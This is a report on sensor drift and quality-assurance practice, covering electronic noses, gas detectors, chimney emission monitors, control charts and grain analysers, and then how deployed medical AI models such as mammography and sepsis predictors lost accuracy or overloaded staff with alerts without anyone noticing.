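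Training across the seasons may therefore prevent many failures. It did not prevent the failure of the uncorrected model at the waste plant, because the training samples, taken from March to September, did not include the fault. Kiselev and colleagues conclude that changes in the air matter more than ageing, and they saw no poisoning. Their electronic nose was in an ordinary room, where poisons are probably less of a threat than beside a waste plant.

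### Cheap air sensors beside official stations

Low-cost air-quality sensors measure the concentration of a pollutant rather than naming smells, so researchers can place one beside an official monitoring station and compare the two continuously. They cannot do this for a smell category such as "compost". According to *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring*, the US Environmental Protection Agency and its partners made such comparisons at more than 70 sites with PurpleAir sensors, which measure fine particles and are popular with private users. They derived a nationwide correction, and in some evaluations the corrected readings had a correlation of up to about 97 per cent with official ones. Correlation alone can hide a loss of sensitivity, because a sensor that always reads half the true value would still be perfectly correlated with it.

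These comparisons show why laboratory calibration is not enough. *Calibration and Inter-Unit Consistency Assessment of an Electrochemical Sensor System* reports that laboratory calibration often leads to considerable errors outdoors, because the laboratory usually supplies only the gas of interest. Calibration beside an official station works better at first, but *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, a study of sensors in New York, notes that accuracy can fall over seasons or years as the weather, the pollution and the sensors change. Regularly recalibrating a large network may cost so much that cheap sensors lose their advantage.

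A short trial can miss drift that appears later. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* cites a study in which the average bias of PurpleAir sensors rose sharply after three and a half years, with worse results in hot and humid regions. *Validation and Correction of PM2.5 Mass Concentrations*, a two-year comparison of other consumer monitors in Colorado, found little drift. These results are compatible because Colorado is dry and the second study lasted much less time than the PurpleAir sensors took to deteriorate.

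### Recalibrating the least certain sensor first

An operator with many sensors and a limited budget has to decide which to recalibrate and when. In *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025) base this decision on uncertainty. Each calibration measures a sensor's baseline and sensitivity. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, then fits a smooth curve to the past values of each and calculates a margin of error for the present. The margin tends to widen with time since the last calibration, and it widens faster for a sensor whose earlier calibrations varied a lot.

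The number of calibrations per hour for each sensor is

f = f_min + F × u/U

where f_min is a guaranteed minimum, F is the part of the budget left over for all the sensors, u is this sensor's uncertainty and U is the total. For example, an operator with four sensors can afford eight calibrations every 100 hours. Each sensor gets at least one, which leaves four to share out. If one sensor accounts for 70 per cent of the uncertainty and the others for 10 per cent each, the first gets 3.8 calibrations per 100 hours, or one every 26 hours. The others get 1.4 each, or one every 71 hours. The actual program changes these intervals gradually.

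Hurst and colleagues tested the method on four dissolved-oxygen sensors in a laboratory tank for 17 days. It reduced the mean squared error by 11.4 per cent on average compared with calibrating at fixed intervals, but the error rose by 10 per cent when the budget allowed a calibration every 10 hours. The method helped the least stable sensor most and made the stable ones slightly less accurate.

The same curves worked less well for predicting drift between calibrations. For three of the four sensors, using them was about as accurate as keeping the last calibration until the next one. Uncertainty can thus be useful for planning calibrations even when drift is hard to predict.

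The method assumes that baseline and sensitivity change smoothly. A sudden jump like the one at the waste plant would not widen the margin of error, which depends on past calibrations and not the latest readings. The sensor might even be low on the list because it had been stable until then. Hurst and colleagues include the guaranteed minimum so that stable sensors are not ignored, and it also limits how long such a fault can last.

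### Faults between visits and unpublished trials

At the waste plant, the researchers collected no samples between September 2024 and March 2025, and Ratti and Capelli do not say when the jump occurred. A monitor running the uncorrected model could have missed nearly all organic-waste odours for up to six months before anyone tested it. The trial involved only one instrument and one fault, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur or whether the same corrections would work on another.

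Tests with samples from known sources can also miss errors caused by unexpected sources. In a composting hall, Romain and Nicolas converted the sensors' response into odour strength and set an alarm at 700 odour units. They marked one event in the record as exhaust from a passing truck. A test that uses only compost samples won't show how the monitor responds to truck exhaust.

Published trials may also give too favourable a picture. Kiselev and colleagues write that doubts about stability ended several research and production programmes for electronic noses. A group that abandons an instrument has less reason to publish its results than one that finds a way to correct the drift, and nobody knows how many failed trials went unpublished.

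## Operating practice: known-gas tests and control charts in regulated measurement

At the Italian waste plant, the odour monitor went about six months without a test on known samples. For many other gas instruments, regulators and safety agencies expect a test with a known gas every day or every few weeks. They also specify who does the test and what happens if the instrument fails. Some of these rules date from the 1980s, while a European standard for electronic noses is still in draft.

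### Daily tests of portable gas detectors

Workers carry portable gas detectors into tanks, manholes and other places where the air may be toxic, explosive or short of oxygen. OSHA's *Calibrating and Testing Direct-Reading Monitors* (2024), a bulletin from the US workplace safety agency, describes three procedures. In a bump test, the user briefly exposes the detector to enough gas to set off all its alarms. In a calibration check, the user compares the reading with the concentration printed on the gas cylinder. The two should agree within the manufacturer's limits, typically 10 to 20 per cent. In a full calibration, the user adjusts the detector until its reading matches a certified gas.

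A bump test shows that gas reaches the sensor and that the alarms work, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a detector's alarm is set at 10 per cent of the lower explosive limit and the test gas is at 50 per cent. A sensor that has lost three-quarters of its sensitivity reads 12.5 per cent, so the alarm sounds and the detector passes, although in use the alarm wouldn't sound until the gas reached 40 per cent. A calibration check would reveal the fault because it compares the reading with the test gas's known concentration.

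A full calibration would multiply this sensor's readings by four, which would correct them for the test gas. It would not restore the sensor's surface, and the correction might be wrong for other gases, since poisoning can weaken the response to methane before the response to pentane. OSHA recommends keeping calibration records for the life of each instrument, which lets an operator spot a sensor that keeps drifting. Badly damaged sensors are easier to catch because they often trigger a failure message during calibration or can't be adjusted far enough.

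An OSHA bulletin follows the manufacturers' trade association in recommending a bump test or calibration check before each day's use of a gas monitor. If the monitor fails, the user should calibrate it fully, and if that fails too, the employer should take it out of service. The bulletin creates no new legal duties, but several OSHA standards do require employers to use gas monitors.

The test gas can also be wrong. Reactive gases such as hydrogen sulphide and chlorine stay stable in the cylinder for only a limited time. If the concentration in an old cylinder has fallen by a fifth, an accurate detector appears to read 20 per cent low, and adjusting it to match the label makes every later reading 25 per cent too high. OSHA therefore warns against using any test gas after its expiry date.

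The only failure rate here comes from a vendor. *Bump testing portable gas detectors* (2010), an article in the trade magazine HSM, reports a finding by the manufacturer Industrial Scientific that about three in every 1,000 detectors in daily use were likely to fail a bump test. The company first based this figure on more than 27,000 detectors and later on nearly 47,000. If the rate applies to each day's test, a site with 100 detectors would find a faulty one about every three days, but the article does not make clear whether it does. The article also does not separate weakened sensors from blocked inlets or broken alarms, and it promotes automatic test stations and subscription services.

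### A detector that responded only to its test gas

A daily test can also give a false sense of safety if it uses a different substance from the one in the workplace. HSE's *Failure to detect dangerous gas/vapour due to incorrect specification of sample tube* (2020) describes a fatal explosion in Britain. Before hot work (work such as welding that can ignite a vapour), someone tested the area with a detector that drew in air through a sampling tube. It showed no flammable vapour, so the work went ahead.

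Vapour was present but had stuck to the inside of the tube. Investigators later tested the same detector and tube in a laboratory. The detector responded to methane, the calibration gas, in less than five seconds. With the real substance at half its lower explosive limit, the tube delayed the first reading above zero by more than a minute, much longer than a worker would normally spend testing one spot. The reading took over 15 minutes to reach 90 per cent of its final value.

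The detector was also unsuitable for this substance, according to the manufacturer's technical information, and nobody had entered the correction factor needed for a gas other than methane. HSE concluded that with only these two mistakes, the reading would still have been high enough to stop the work.

The detector met its specification throughout, and it would have passed a methane bump test through the same tube. HSE now recommends that, where practicable, at least the first bump test for a new use or tube include both the tube and the real substance. For a flammable liquid, the vapour above a sample in a jar may be enough. According to the alert, most detector manuals give little or no guidance on choosing a suitable tube material.

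### Chimney monitors in the United States

Many industrial plants must continuously measure sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides or other pollutants in their chimneys to show that they comply with emission limits. EPA's *Procedure 1. Quality Assurance Requirements for Gas Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems* (2023) sets out the checks for these monitors, and the procedure has applied since December 1987.

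The plant must check for drift in both baseline and sensitivity at least once a day, using two concentrations, one at or near zero and one high. A reference gas must enter before any filters or other conditioning equipment and pass through as much of the sampling probe as practical, so that the check may reveal a blocked or absorbent sampling line. The plant may instead use a sealed gas cell or an optical filter, but a filter inside the analyser can't test the line.

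The consequences depend on the drift limit for the type of monitor. With an invented limit of 5 parts per million (ppm), they would be:

| Drift in the daily check | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10 ppm | The plant must adjust the monitor |
| More than 10 ppm on five consecutive days | The monitor is "out of control" from the fifth check |
| More than 20 ppm once | The monitor is "out of control" from the previous day's check |

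While a monitor is out of control, the plant can't use the monitor's data to calculate compliance or count them towards the minimum amount it has to collect. This gives the plant a reason to repair the monitor quickly. A related but stricter US rule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires plants that burn hazardous waste to stop burning it immediately if the monitoring data are not good enough.

The plant must also audit the monitor every quarter. In at least one of every four quarters, a separate reference method must measure the chimney gas at the same time as the monitor. In the other quarters, the plant may test the monitor with certified gas, three times at each of two concentrations. The monitor's average error must normally be within 15 per cent, with small absolute differences allowed for low readings. If the monitor fails in two consecutive quarters, the plant must revise its procedures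 or modify or replace the monitor.

EPA also supplies samples to check the laboratory work behind some reference methods. The example report form leaves the true values for the agency to fill in, so analysts can't adjust their results to match.

After a very large daily error, Procedure 1 excludes the plant's data back to the previous day's check, but after a failed audit, it excludes data only from the end of the audit sampling. If a leak opens upstream of the point where the daily reference gas enters, the monitor passes every daily check while outside air dilutes the chimney gas. The yearly comparison finds the error months later, but Procedure 1 does not exclude the data from those months.

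EPA requires monitors that correct their own drift to record either the uncorrected reading or the size of the correction. Without that record, a monitor's loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for months because its corrected readings of the test gas would still be accurate.

### Independent measurements under the European standard

The European standard for chimney monitors, EN 14181, divides the work between manufacturers, plants and outside laboratories. The Environment Agency's *Monitoring stack emissions* (2025), the official guidance for England, describes four stages:

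| Stage | Responsible | When | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Manufacturer | Before installation | Tests of the monitor type against performance standards |
| Calibration | Accredited laboratory | At installation, then at least every five years | At least 15 parallel measurements over at least three days |
| Drift checks | Plant | Weekly for one type of chart, often less frequently for another | Readings at zero and with a known gas or other reference |
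| Annual test | Accredited laboratory | Every year | Usually five parallel measurements |

The laboratory also checks whether the plant has been doing its drift checks. If the annual test shows that the calibration is no longer valid, the plant needs a new full calibration. It has six months after a failure to finish investigations, repairs and retests.

The guidance requires a test gas for every pollutant with an emission limit. A plant can use fewer only if it shows that the monitor's drift for one gas predicts its drift for another with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.99. The silicone-poisoned sensor described earlier would probably not qualify, because it lost sensitivity to acetone faster than to hydrogen.

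The guidance also covers changes in the inputs. A new calibration may be necessary after a change of fuel or process, even if the monitor is working properly. EN 14181 also requires one if more than 5 per cent of a week's readings fall outside the calibrated range in more than five weeks between annual tests. The Environment Agency accepts 10 per cent. It found that short spikes in emissions were triggering new calibrations that brought no improvement.

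Parallel measurements are less useful when a plant is very clean, because the points all lie close together near zero and the laboratory can't determine the monitor's sensitivity from them. The plant may not raise its emissions for the test. For gases, the laboratory can use a reference gas instead, but no reference material accurately imitates dust. The Environment Agency therefore treats some dust readings as only indicative. The plant must arrange a full calibration within six months if seven daily averages in a row exceed 2.5 milligrams per cubic metre.

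A plant that replaces a monitor with an identical one may keep the old calibration at first, but must watch for sudden changes in emissions or in the test-gas readings. If it sees one, it must repeat the parallel measurements of the annual test. This precaution is sensible because the Belgian group's electronic nose often misclassified compost after a like-for-like sensor replacement.

### How a control chart adds up small errors

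A plant that checks its monitor every week has to decide whether a small error is drift or noise. Temperature and pressure also change the readings slightly. The Environment Agency therefore advises plants to adjust the monitor only if it has drifted.

Suppose the errors in the test-gas readings have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per cubic metre, the value the guidance suggests for nitrogen oxides at waste incinerators with a daily limit of 100. If the plant corrected for the full error after every check, each correction would carry the noise from one reading into the next. The standard deviation would rise to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so adjusting a monitor that had not drifted would make it less accurate.

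Control charts help a plant avoid this. A Shewhart chart judges each reading separately. With a limit of three standard deviations, the plant would act on any error of 6 or more. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up errors from successive checks:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the error in check t, and S starts at zero. The chart subtracts a small allowance k at each check so that noise doesn't build up, and it raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for negative errors.

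With an allowance of 1 and a limit of 10, a steady error of 3 adds 2 to the sum at every check. The table also shows a noisy series with the same average.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady error | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Noisy error | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

In both cases the sum passes 10 on the sixth check, although no single error reaches 6. Without noise, the Shewhart chart would never detect this drift. With normally distributed noise, about 7 per cent of readings would exceed 6, so the Shewhart chart would take 15 weekly checks on average, while the CUSUM chart would take about six. The CUSUM chart would also raise fewer false alarms on a healthy monitor, about one every nine years compared with one every seven for the Shewhart chart.

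The Shewhart chart is faster for some larger jumps. It would catch an error of 8 on the first check, while the sum would reach only 7 and need a second check. A steady error of 1 or less never builds up in the sum, so the plant has to choose an allowance small enough for the sum to catch the errors that matter.

The results also depend on a realistic estimate of the noise. The Environment Agency warns that limits based on a few test-gas readings taken under unusually steady conditions can be too tight and cause false alarms. An older trade article from Envirotech Online reports that people considered one method of setting the limits too complicated for routine use. It adds that the need for charts is less obvious if the monitor checks itself and raises its own alarm.

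Operators can use a control chart to track any error they measure repeatedly, including an AI model's error rate on known cases. But the chart can detect only errors that show up when the known samples are tested. For example, a chart of methane readings would have stayed flat before the British explosion.

### Grain analysers that share one model

Networks of near-infrared grain analysers are a closer parallel to deployed AI, because many instruments run the same learned model. Protein content affects the price of wheat, so a difference between two instruments' readings can cost the buyer or the seller money. The US Department of Agriculture lists three Foss analysers for official wheat tests. Two use the same numbered version of a neural network, and the third uses its own. An inspector therefore can't retrain the model to suit local wheat without leaving the official system.

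This practice is about 30 years old. *The Standardisation of Infratec 1221 near Infrared Transmission Instruments* (Büchmann and Runfors, 1995) discusses standardising the analysers that Denmark's network used to measure protein and moisture in grain. *Advantages of Using Artificial Neural Networks Calibration Techniques to Near-Infrared Agricultural Data* (2001) reports that neural networks had been used commercially in agriculture since the mid-1990s and that about 15 countries used shared grain models. A European working group, listed in iTeh's *CEN/TC 338/WG 9*, took on standardising the method for wheat and barley, including the neural network and its database.

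In a typical network, a central laboratory keeps a master instrument and sends the same check samples to every site. Dry wheat changes slowly, so the samples stay usable in transit. Suppose the master reads 10, 12 and 14 per cent protein in three samples, and a local instrument reads 10.3, 12.3 and 14.3. The operator subtracts 0.3 from the local readings, which is the slope-and-bias correction described earlier, with a slope of 1.

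This keeps the instruments consistent with one another but not necessarily correct. If the shared model overestimates the protein in a new wheat variety by half a percentage point, every instrument, including the master, makes the same error. To find and correct it, the laboratory has to measure the protein in some of the new wheat by a chemical method and update the model for the whole network.

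### What decades of use can prove

The evidence for these practices is uneven. For portable detectors, the vendor's records suggest that daily bump tests find faulty instruments, and HSE's laboratory measurements explain why a test could not have helped in one case. Neither source shows how many accidents the tests prevent.

The main evidence for daily checks on chimney monitors is long use. US plants have had to carry them out since 1987, which shows that frequent tests with known gas are practical on an industrial scale. It does not show what share of faults the checks catch, and Procedure 1 gives no failure rates. The procedure's limits of twice and four times the drift specification, and of 15 per cent in an audit, may be sound, but it gives no reasons for them.

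The data for a better test should exist, because plants report their drift checks and audits to the agency together. If monitors that passed their daily checks often failed the next audit, the daily checks would be missing important faults. According to the English guidance, the Environment Agency relaxed the 5 per cent trigger because of experience with unnecessary calibrations, so at least that rule has changed in response to results.

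Grain networks have also been in use for a long time. Sellers have a reason to complain if protein readings are too low, and buyers if they are too high. Their complaints should expose large errors, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point could go unnoticed for years.

### Standards for electronic noses

Electronic noses lack an equivalent of the certified gas cylinder. Cipriano and Capelli (2019), in *Evolution of Electronic Noses from Research Objects to Engineered Environmental Odour Monitoring*, point out that environmental odours are mixtures of hundreds of compounds that nobody can reproduce exactly. A test with a pure gas is repeatable but doesn't show whether the instrument recognises compost. A test with compost is realistic, but next year's compost will be different. Existing national standards deal with this in different ways:

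| Standard | Tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| NTA 9055 (Netherlands, 2012) | No specific procedure | None |
| VDI 3518-3 (Germany, 2018) | At least three test gases, and comparison with human assessors | Deviation of at most 30 per cent in the technical tests |
| UNI 11761 (Italy, 2019, revised 2023) | Reference gases at the manufacturer, real odours after training, and periodic checks | None so far |

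Cipriano and Capelli consider the Dutch document too generic to standardise anything. They find the German guideline thorough but worry that fixed minimum requirements may be premature for a young technology. They consider EN 14181 the only validated scheme among those they reviewed, but say it was written for other instruments and would need major changes.

The Italian standard borrows its structure from EN 14181, the standard for chimney emissions. An annex to Italy's official odour guidelines, *Allegato A.5 IOMS (Instrumental Odour Monitoring System)*, names the Italian standard as the reference for electronic noses. The 2019 proposal that Cipriano and Capelli reviewed called for at least 15 comparisons with a human panel, spread over at least four days. EN 14181 uses the same number, but 15 is small for a test of odour classes, because an instrument that is right only 82 per cent of the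 time would still get all 15 right about once in 20 attempts.

The tutorial *Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS) in Practice* (Bax, 2026) notes that the Italian standard and the European drafts set no acceptance limits for test results yet. In its example from a waste plant, two electronic noses identified 28 of 29 and 33 of 34 test samples correctly. The spread of the odour-strength estimates was 3.92, above the limit of 3 for human panels, but the tutorial describes the estimates as comparable with the panel's. Without an agreed limit, a plant and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that instrument had passed.

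Cipriano and Capelli write that any change to an electronic nose after its field calibration formally invalidates the result, and they want the settings locked and encrypted. But some of the drift corrections in the 16-month waste-plant trial would require refitting the clean-air reference as the sensors age, which a locked instrument can't do. The English chimney rules allow a monitor to make small automatic adjustments if it was certified to work this way and records each one. A standard for electronic noses could likewise certify the updating procedure instead of one fixed set of numbers.

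Work on the European standard began around 2015, and the first attempt ended after more than five years and 20 meetings without an approved draft, according to *Standard development on IOMS halted*. A second attempt has got further. *Working Group 41 of CEN Dealing with IOMSs Met in Paris* (2025) reports that the group had reviewed around 150 comments and finished drafting the first two of three parts.

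*Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS)* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, dates the published draft of Part 1, on definitions, to November 2026. It dates the draft of Part 2, on technical specifications and quality checks, to December 2026. Part 3 covers field validation, which tests whether a trained instrument recognises real odours. DIN lists Part 3 as a technical specification, which has less weight than a full European standard. Bax expects publication in 2027.

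Regulators began relying on electronic noses before the standard was ready. Cipriano and Capelli cite a French regulation that lets rendering plants, which process animal remains, take fewer periodic odour measurements if they install electronic noses for permanent monitoring. This saves money, but it may also remove the independent measurements that could reveal drift.

In Italy, environmental permits have required electronic noses at some refineries since 2018. Ilacqua, Lotrecchiano and colleagues (2026), in *eNose Technology*, describe networks of 19, 13 and 2 instruments at three sites. The alarm thresholds are based on the instruments' own readings during a period of normal operation. Only one reading in 1,000 from that period exceeded the highest threshold. If a signal stays above that threshold for more than three minutes, the refinery starts an investigation. In one case, staff traced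 the alarm to a passing tanker.

These alarms work only while the sensors stay sensitive. If a sensor weakens, the refinery sees fewer alarms. Ilacqua and colleagues show that the signal from one instrument near a wastewater plant stayed almost flat at zero for a whole day, and they present this as a period of stable operation. They may well be right, but a poisoned sensor could produce the same record, and the paper gives no results from tests with known odours that would rule this out.

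## Records of deployed AI: image and risk models that declined unnoticed

An AI model in a hospital, like an electronic nose at a refinery, can produce results for a long time before anyone knows which were right. If a mammography model misses a cancer, doctors may discover it only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Staff are likely to notice other changes sooner, such as a sudden rise in alerts.

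### A mammography threshold that flagged too many women

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model that scores mammograms for signs of cancer and flags every woman whose score exceeds a threshold. They first ran it on images of 115,973 women from 2015 and 2016. It found 54 per cent of the cancers, including those that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader had found 44 per cent. The model would have called back 6.5 per cent of the women for further tests, and the first reader 5.5 per cent.

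In 2023, the researchers ran the model at two London screening services without letting its results affect anyone's care. They based the thresholds on data from 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the model was flagging two to three times as many women as the human readers did, so they raised the thresholds for the remaining four weeks.

| Women called back | Model, old threshold | Human reader, same period | Model, new threshold | Human reader, same period |
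|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

A higher rate of cancer among these women is unlikely to explain the high call-back rate, because the human readers examined the same women and called them back no more often than readers had in the earlier data.

The model still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and new data when counting only cancers found at the same screening. A hospital that monitored only AUC would therefore have missed the problem. The scores and threshold were mismatched, as they were after the scanner changes described earlier.

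Kelly and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a shift in the data between 2016 and 2023. In the earlier test, the model had already called back 10.9 per cent of women on one manufacturer's newer machines, compared with 6.3 per cent on its older ones. But only 4,692 cases came from the newer machines, compared with 77,840 from the older ones, so the difference hardly affected the overall average. Newer equipment may explain part of the rise in London.

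The call-back rate changed visibly within two weeks because every woman counts towards it. A loss of recall would have taken much longer to detect. Human readers found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study. At that rate, about 29 of the 3,678 women in the first period would have had cancer. If the model's recall had fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, it would have missed about three more cancers, too few to distinguish from chance. Kelly and colleagues also report large week-to-week differences, which make drift harder to recognise.

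### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updates its risk score every 15 minutes and can send an alert when the score is high. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. It explains that the pandemic had changed the patient population and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus, just as an electronic nose can give the same reading for a different gas after sensor poisoning.

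In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report that a hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many alerts. The researchers then tallied alerts at 24 hospitals, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
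|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the higher alert rate. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the rate would have been 14 per cent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The actual rate was 21 per cent, so the hospitals must also have been treating more patients with high scores.

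Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and their counts do not show how many alerts were false. Many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The Michigan case is therefore good evidence that a shift can overload staff with alerts, but weaker evidence that the model became less accurate.

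### A model that was weak from the start

The sepsis model had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. With the alert threshold at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, a recall of 33 per cent. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, only about 12 per cent of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported.

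Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well this way without warning anyone early.

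None of this shows that the model got worse, because a hospital would have to measure its accuracy in the same way at two different times, and the Michigan validation covers a single period soon after the model's release. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same model at four health systems between 2023 and 2025 and found AUCs ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. These figures do not show that it had improved since 2019 either, because the researchers used a different definition of sepsis and three of the four health systems were new.

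Differences between hospitals can look like changes over time. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opened a cancer ward might therefore see the model's accuracy fall even if Epic had not changed the software.

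Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for it, and it beat the first version at every site. But the threshold needed for a recall of 60 per cent was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer of its cases. Even with the threshold set for each hospital, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

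More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation. A model that is weak from the start can stay in use for years without getting worse, and an alarm that compares its current accuracy with its accuracy at installation would not detect the weakness.

### Failures that stopped the results

Some failures are hard to overlook, such as when an algorithm returns no result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff developed. The clinic began releasing such algorithms in 2019 but started systematic monitoring only in the spring of 2024. Before that, it often learned of a missing result from the radiologist waiting for it.

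| Algorithm's task | What changed | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map nerve tracts in brain scans | The description attached to the images | Weekly runs fell to zero | Staff ran it on request, then updated the routing rules |
| Outline the prostate for radiotherapy | The hospital's technical systems | Weekly runs fell to zero | Staff retired it because an alternative was already in use |
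| Outline arteries in the neck and brain | New CT scanners, which often produced larger images and thinner slices | Frequent crashes | Staff excluded such images and began work on a new model |

A weekly email and control charts of the number of runs revealed the first two problems. The crashes took longer to explain because each one looked like a separate fault. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5 per cent. Staff found the pattern only at the annual review, when they compared the images that had failed with those that hadn't.

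Specialists normally correct the algorithm's outline of the arteries, which takes a median of 19 minutes from start to finish. When the algorithm crashed, they had no outline to correct and needed 44 minutes. On large images, the algorithm often ran for over an hour before it failed, by which time a specialist could have finished the job by hand.

A missing result can be detected without labelled examples, but it is much harder to notice a change that leaves the model running and alters what its inputs mean. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive test, a detectable level of troponin no longer means what it did. A risk model trained on the old results would still receive an ordinary number and produce an ordinary score. Routine updates to patient-record software can cause the same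 problem by changing the definition of a variable.

Mayo Clinic has automatic alerts for some changes of this kind, such as images from a scanner model that the algorithm has not processed before, but it relies on people to find wrong results. For three of the algorithms, the clinic stores the outlines that specialists have corrected, so staff can measure how far the original was from the corrected version. This gives the clinic labelled examples from current scanners without extra labelling work. However, the specialists start from the algorithm's outline and may overlook errors that they would not have made themselves.

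### Ageing models in simulated deployments

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used stored data to study how quickly models tend to lose accuracy, which individual cases do not show. They combined each of 32 datasets with four common types of model, making 128 pairs. The datasets covered patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

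In each simulated deployment, they chose a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a later date. They expressed ageing as a ratio of errors:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the date of deployment, and dT is the time since then. Suppose a model's typical error in predicting a flight delay is 10 minutes at first and 14 minutes a year later. The squared error has nearly doubled, from 100 to 196, so the relative error is 1.96.

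Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91 per cent of the model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. A neural network on the weather data worked well for about a year before it failed, but a simpler linear model remained accurate on the same data. In other cases the median error stayed moderate while the worst errors grew, so an operator who watched only the median would have missed the change. Training on three months of weather data instead of a full year made the errors vary more with the seasons.

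The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes, and they conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data. That goes too far, because a fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and can't grow unless that distribution changes. Their results fit a more modest explanation, that a shift too small to notice on a graph of the outcomes can ruin one model without harming another. For example, a random forest predicts share prices by averaging values from its training data, so it can never predict a price above the highest one in that data. If the share price keeps rising steadily, the forest's error keeps growing.

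The 91 per cent figure also has a narrow basis. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and airports in one country share much of their weather and many of their airlines, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. Vela and colleagues do not state how large an increase in error they counted as degradation. All their models predict numbers, whereas an electronic nose or a cancer detector usually chooses a category. None of the models was in real use, where staff might have retrained or stopped using it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns readers not to treat the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

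Vela and colleagues show that two models can degrade very differently on the same data, so retraining on a fixed schedule is a poor substitute for measuring errors. They recommend measuring a deployed model's error as often as possible. This is easy for flight delays, which are known within hours, but much harder for missed cancers.

### What hospitals and regulators do

Many hospitals install predictive models without testing them on their own patients. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65 per cent used such models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, only 61 per cent had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 44 per cent for bias. In the following year's survey, about four in five hospitals with predictive models reported some evaluation or monitoring after installation. But a hospital could report this whether it only counted alerts or checked every alert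 against the final diagnosis.

Meanwhile, hospitals have had more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81 per cent of US hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025 and 55 per cent used it to help interpret medical images. Hospitals that used AI applied it to more than nine tasks on average. The share with generative AI, which can write clinical notes or messages to patients, rose from 32 to 77 per cent in a year.

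Radiology staff often monitor AI by hand and only after someone has reported a problem, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They rely on informal complaints, occasional audits of past cases and reports of harm. The paper calls these methods inconsistent and says they may not detect new problems promptly.

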